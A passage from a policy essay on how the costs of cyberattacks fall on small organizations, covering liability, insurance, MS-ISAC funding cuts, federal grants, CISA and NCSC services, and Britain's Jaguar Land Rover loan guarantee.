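Suppose the invented 40-person clinic were in Texas and suffered the same attack through its firewall, with a loss of $271,000.

| Who was harmed | Most likely defendant | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Firewall maker | License terms and the economic loss rule |
| The patient who had the stroke | The clinic, perhaps the firewall maker | Proving carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the stroke |
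| Patients whose records leaked | The clinic | Proving a real injury, and the clinic's lack of money |

The clinic would bear nearly all of its own loss, as in Europe. It could also face a HIPAA penalty and suits from two groups of patients. The Texas safe harbor would protect it only from punitive damages, and only if it had the required controls.

The patient who had the stroke may have a harder time suing in the United States than in Europe. The economic loss rule doesn't block claims for bodily injury, but American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and the patient couldn't rely on the European presumptions that ease the burden of proof.

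### When the defendant cannot pay

Plaintiffs can collect only what the defendant can pay, and a small defendant would pay mostly from its insurance. Suppose the clinic has 20,000 patients and a court awards them $100 each, or $2 million in total. The clinic has the usual $1 million policy, which also has to cover its own losses and its lawyers. If its losses take $271,000 and its lawyers $300,000, that leaves $429,000, or about $21 per patient. Without insurance, the patients would compete for the assets of a business that earns perhaps $200,000 a year, and they might force it to close.

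A firm can also lose its insurance after an attack. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity for remote and administrator logins. The company agreed to the cancellation. Insurers have good reason to insist on honest answers, but a firm without security staff is more likely to get such a question wrong.

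Larger companies can run out of money too. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt after a breach that exposed the data of millions of customers. A bankruptcy court approved a settlement of up to $50 million for the company's American customers, with 25 percent going to lawyers, according to Law360's *23andMe Bankruptcy Judge Approves $50M Settlement; Data Breach MDL To Be Dismissed* (2026).

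Requiring every business to carry insurance would help victims collect, but organizations below the line already pay more for worse coverage, and insurers might refuse to cover some of them. A mandate would probably need subsidies or an insurer of last resort. Even then, the insurance would pay after the harm, and a clinic that can't meet payroll next month needs money sooner than a lawsuit can provide it.

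## Defense paid for in common: information sharing, grants and rescue loans

Governments can act sooner than courts by paying for protection before an attack or lending money right after one. The United States has mostly paid for protection, and in 2025 Britain tried emergency lending on a large scale for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

### Security as public health

In *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011), the law scholar Deirdre Mulligan and the computer scientist Fred Schneider compared security to public health. Governments watch for outbreaks, promote vaccination and sometimes quarantine the sick, because one person's infection endangers others. They don't expect families to track epidemics or develop their own vaccines. In security, the equivalent measures are monitoring networks, getting patches installed and isolating infected computers. Mulligan and Schneider also accepted that some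 insecurity will always remain, so their goal was to manage it across the whole population.

The comparison fits some threats better than others. WannaCry spread much like a disease, and a warning about a new attack can help any number of organizations at once. But a default password left unchanged on a water pump in Minnesota endangers one town, and the danger doesn't spread. The case for helping that town is simply that its residents need water and can't switch to a safer supplier.

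### A shared warning service loses its funding

For more than 20 years, federal money let the MS-ISAC offer state and local governments free membership. Its members include school districts, public hospitals and police departments. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the MS-ISAC, says members get warnings about current attacks, help investigating break-ins and access to a round-the-clock security team. The MS-ISAC also collects data from its members through about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, so it can warn other counties when one is attacked.

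Federal support ended in September 2025, after a $10 million cut announced that March, as Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported. The government said the service duplicated other federal programs, but a CISA employee told the trade site Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" planned to make up for the loss. The lowest membership fee, for organizations with budgets under $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year.

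Cybersecurity Dive found that membership fell from 18,574 organizations to 5,618 in about eight months. All 56 states and territories had been members, and 23 remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Kentucky left because it didn't think membership was worth the money.

A fee of $1,495 is less than 0.1 percent of a $2 million town budget, so price alone can't explain the loss of members. Many states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived, and a town that had never paid for the service had nobody assigned to argue for it. Protection has probably fallen less than membership, because the center has started removing members that neither paid nor canceled, beginning with those that used few of its services.

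Still, charging for warnings is wasteful, because a warning costs about the same to send to 18,000 organizations as to 5,000, and a fee shuts out towns that would have cost almost nothing to include. Investigating break-ins costs more with each case, because each one takes up somebody's time. The center subsidizes some poor members, but in mid-2026 only 254 of its 1,592 members with budgets under $25 million got a discount or free membership.

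States can pay on behalf of their towns. Texas bought an MS-ISAC membership through November 2026 that more than 6,000 public bodies could use, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. But MS-ISAC counted only 2,895 extra organizations under all 15 of its statewide memberships. If Texas was one of the 15, most of its eligible bodies hadn't enrolled, even though membership was free for them.

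### Federal grants

The 2021 infrastructure law provided $1 billion over four years for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. States had to direct 80 percent of the money toward local governments. The Census Bureau counted about 90,000 local governments in 2022, including school districts and other special districts. Split evenly, that share would be about $2,200 per government per year, enough for a few basic tools but not for an employee. States could get more from the money by buying services for many towns at once.

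Recipients also had to contribute their own money, and the required share grew every year. An official in North Dakota, which used its grants partly for security assessments, told StateScoop that the rising share had made participation untenable for many local governments. A matching rule is meant to show that a town takes the project seriously, but it also excludes committed towns that have no money.

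The program and the MS-ISAC could have supported each other. According to the same employee, CISA was steering local governments toward the grants to offset their new costs. But the rules for the program's final year, published in August 2025, barred spending the grants on MS-ISAC services. In June 2026 FEMA, the disaster agency that administers the grants, explained that recipients could buy individual services but not a membership that bundles several, because the agency couldn't tell whether the bundle's price was reasonable (StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*). An undated announcement, the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says the grants can pay for membership too, which could confuse local governments.

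The program lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, but without money for new grants (StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants*, 2025). The House passed a longer renewal by unanimous consent in November 2025 (NACo's *Reauthorize state and local cybersecurity grant program*), but the bill stalled in the Senate. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year (Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026).

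Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee when Democrats take over Congress, has promised to extend the program. Meanwhile, the people who know local governments best have become more pessimistic. The share of state security chiefs who were "not very confident" in the defenses of local governments and colleges rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 63 percent in 2026, according to a survey by Deloitte and the states' association of technology chiefs. (Deloitte sells security advice to governments.)

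### Free scanning

CISA also offers free scans for known flaws in an organization's internet-facing systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that organizations in the program cut their average time to fix a flaw from 60 days to 30 between August 2022 and August 2024. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the scans.

Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, reviewed earlier data in which the average number of exposed flaws that attackers were known to use fell from 0.47 to 0.37 per organization over five months. A rough calculation suggests that new members with fewer flaws account for only part of that drop. Enrollment grew from 3,678 to 5,907 over 14 months, which suggests that about 800 organizations joined in those five. Even if none of them had a single such flaw, the average would have dropped only to about 0.40, so some existing members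 probably fixed theirs.

But Peterson also found that the scans seemed to have little effect on risky services left open to the internet, such as outdated remote-login programs. The scans covered only the network addresses that an organization supplied, and at the time they didn't check for the protocols that industrial controllers use. Such scans would have missed the unrecorded cellular modems that CISA warned about after the July 2026 water attacks.

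In September 2026, CISA ended six free cybersecurity assessments for operators of critical infrastructure because of its workload. The head of an industry group said that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The agency had lost nearly a third of its staff and was trying to rehire, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

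### Britain's central services

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs several protections that work without anyone signing up. One gets hosting companies to take down fake websites that imitate the government. In its first-year report, published in 2018, the NCSC said such sites now typically stayed online for about 10 hours, down from 42. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords) fell from over 5 percent to about 3 percent. Some criminals may have moved their sites abroad, but a site taken down within hours catches fewer people wherever it is hosted.

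A small firm benefits from these takedowns even if it has never heard of the NCSC. Since 2022 the agency has also scanned internet-facing systems across the country, unless their owners opt out. Peterson wanted CISA to do the same for key sectors, partly because the data would be more representative.

Central services can scan for flaws and warn organizations about them, but they can't make the repairs. For weeks before the WannaCry worm arrived, NHS trusts had warnings about the flaw it used. The NCSC's services also didn't prevent the most expensive cyberattack in British history.

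### The Jaguar Land Rover rescue

That attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) on September 1, 2025, and its factories began to restart about five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates major attacks, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, spread over some 5,000 organizations. JLR bore more than half, so the others lost less than £190,000 each on average, but a small parts maker with one big customer could have lost far more.

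The government responded by guaranteeing up to 80 percent of a five-year, £1.5 billion bank loan to JLR, according to The Guardian. Taxpayers could lose up to £1.2 billion if JLR defaulted, but would profit from the fee it pays for the guarantee if it repaid the loan.

Suppliers were supposed to benefit because JLR would have the cash to pay them. But a supplier that delivered nothing for five weeks has no new invoices, so prompt payment helps only with what JLR already owed. A firm two or three steps down the chain sells to another supplier and depends on that company to pass the money on. The economist David Bailey told Treasury Today that the support didn't appear to guarantee that funds would reach the far end of the supply chain. The Guardian reported that some small suppliers said their cash problems were getting worse.

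JLR also set up its own financing scheme for qualifying suppliers. A minister told Parliament that small businesses were getting support through it but that "more work needs to be done" (Westminster Brief). No public figure appears to exist for how much of the guaranteed loan reached suppliers. When asked for one in March 2026, the same minister replied that JLR was best placed to understand its suppliers' needs (Parallel Parliament, *Jaguar Land Rover*, 2026). JLR also decides when to draw on the loan and how much to take (Beyond the Vote, *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee*, 2025). The government could have required JLR to publish the amounts as a condition of the guarantee.

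### Why a clinic gets no rescue

The business secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government helped JLR instead of its suppliers partly because checking each supplier would have taken a long time. He also said many small suppliers might have failed the credit criteria of UK Export Finance, the agency behind the guarantee (Beyond the Vote (2025)).

Some invented numbers show why a finance ministry would agree. Suppose JLR had a 3 percent chance of defaulting, and the lenders would then recover nothing. The expected cost to taxpayers would be £36 million, before counting the fee. If the government instead guaranteed 80 percent of 5,000 loans of £100,000 each, and 15 percent of the borrowers defaulted, the cost would be £60 million for a third as much lending. Officials would also have to check 5,000 applications instead of one.

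The government measured success by jobs and export earnings. JLR employs 34,000 people and its supply chain another 120,000. About 3,850 clinics with 40 employees each would have to fail to put as many jobs at risk, and they would fail in different months in different towns. A clinic doesn't export anything, so it couldn't have used this guarantee, and neither measure would have included its patients' health.

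Small organizations get emergency money when many of them fail at once. After the attack on Change Healthcare, Medicare advanced $3.3 billion to hospitals and doctors. A clinic hit alone by ransomware would have had no such program to apply to, even if its losses were larger. A standing fund for small organizations could close this gap, but it would have to choose between paying quickly and checking applicants carefully. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain lent to small firms within days by letting them confirm their own eligibility, and lost a lot of money to fraud.

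### Three objections

**Weaker incentives.** People who are protected from a loss may take less care to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Whether public help has this effect depends on the kind of help. Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance of losing $200,000 in an attack and can halve that chance for $6,000. The precaution is worth buying because it saves the town $10,000 on average. If the government promised to cover half of any loss, the town would save only $5,000, less than the precaution costs, and might not buy it. A free scan strengthens the town's incentive because it shows where its own effort will do the most good.

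This fits the record of CISA's scanning program, where organizations fixed flaws faster instead of relaxing. Rescues deserve more suspicion, because JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance and other large companies may now expect similar help. However, JLR has to repay its loan and its owners still took a very large loss, so any company would still pay to avoid an attack.

**Poor targeting.** This objection has more support. Most of the programs require an organization to do something first, which favors those with more staff.

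| Help | What an organization must do first | Who tends to miss out |
|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC | Pay a fee and enroll, unless its state pays | Small towns, especially where the state left |
| Federal grants | Find matching money | Towns with nothing to contribute |
| CISA's scans | Sign up and list its network addresses | Owners who don't know what they have online |
| NCSC takedowns and scans | Nothing | Owners who can't act on a warning |
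| JLR guarantee | Supply JLR and wait to be paid | Firms further down the supply chain |

The first two programs serve only public bodies, so they exclude private firms. *Open Letter to Prioritize Community Cybersecurity* (Dissent, 2024), addressed to American officials, argues that Washington's focus on national security leaves small towns, rural schools and food banks overlooked. Poor targeting is a reason to change the programs' conditions rather than to abandon the programs. It would be easy to drop the matching requirement for small towns and to enroll them automatically when their state pays. According to Deloitte, about a fifth of states are already moving toward shared monitoring and recovery services for their local governments, schools and hospitals.

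A government that monitors organizations' networks for attacks could also use that access to spy on their owners, and the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency. The risk depends on where the monitoring takes place. An outside scan reveals only what any attacker can see, but sensors inside a network, or a service that checks every web address an employee visits, can reveal much more. The MS-ISAC reduces the risk by putting a nonprofit between local governments and federal agencies.

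The comparison with public health is weakest here, because quarantine is compulsory and none of the programs described here can force an owner to disconnect a dangerous device. This limit protects owners from overreach, but it also means that a water controller that still has its factory password can stay online for years.

### Relying on companies and donors

Private money has replaced some of the lost public support. The group DEF CON Franklin is raising philanthropic grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems, though its founder said the federal government ultimately has to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The Water Watch Center, which opened in August 2026, had heard from more than 100 water systems in 26 states by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed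 up for cyber help*). That is a good start, but the country has more than 150,000 such systems.

OpenAI's pledge of $1 billion in subsidized access nominally matches the entire four-year federal grant program, but the credits buy only OpenAI's products. A state could spend a grant on a technician, a backup system or a new controller. When the credits run out, a town that has built its security routine around a subsidized model could face a bill it can't pay, or have to rebuild that routine around something else.

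Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that AI companies have limited reasons to pay for national defense. The companies gain good publicity and safer software but have no duty to protect the public. Ji and Lohn think AI companies share responsibility for the threats they create, but that coordination and recovery should remain the government's job. CSIS likewise wants Congress to fund help for small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities.

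Public money can disappear too, as it did for the MS-ISAC after two decades of free service to its members. A levy on software makers or AI developers could provide steadier income if the law reserved the money for shared defense, but it would be hard to design well. A flat charge would not reward careful companies, while a charge for each flaw would encourage companies to hide the flaws they find. The makers of free downloadable models have little revenue to tax, and some of the most important of them are in China.
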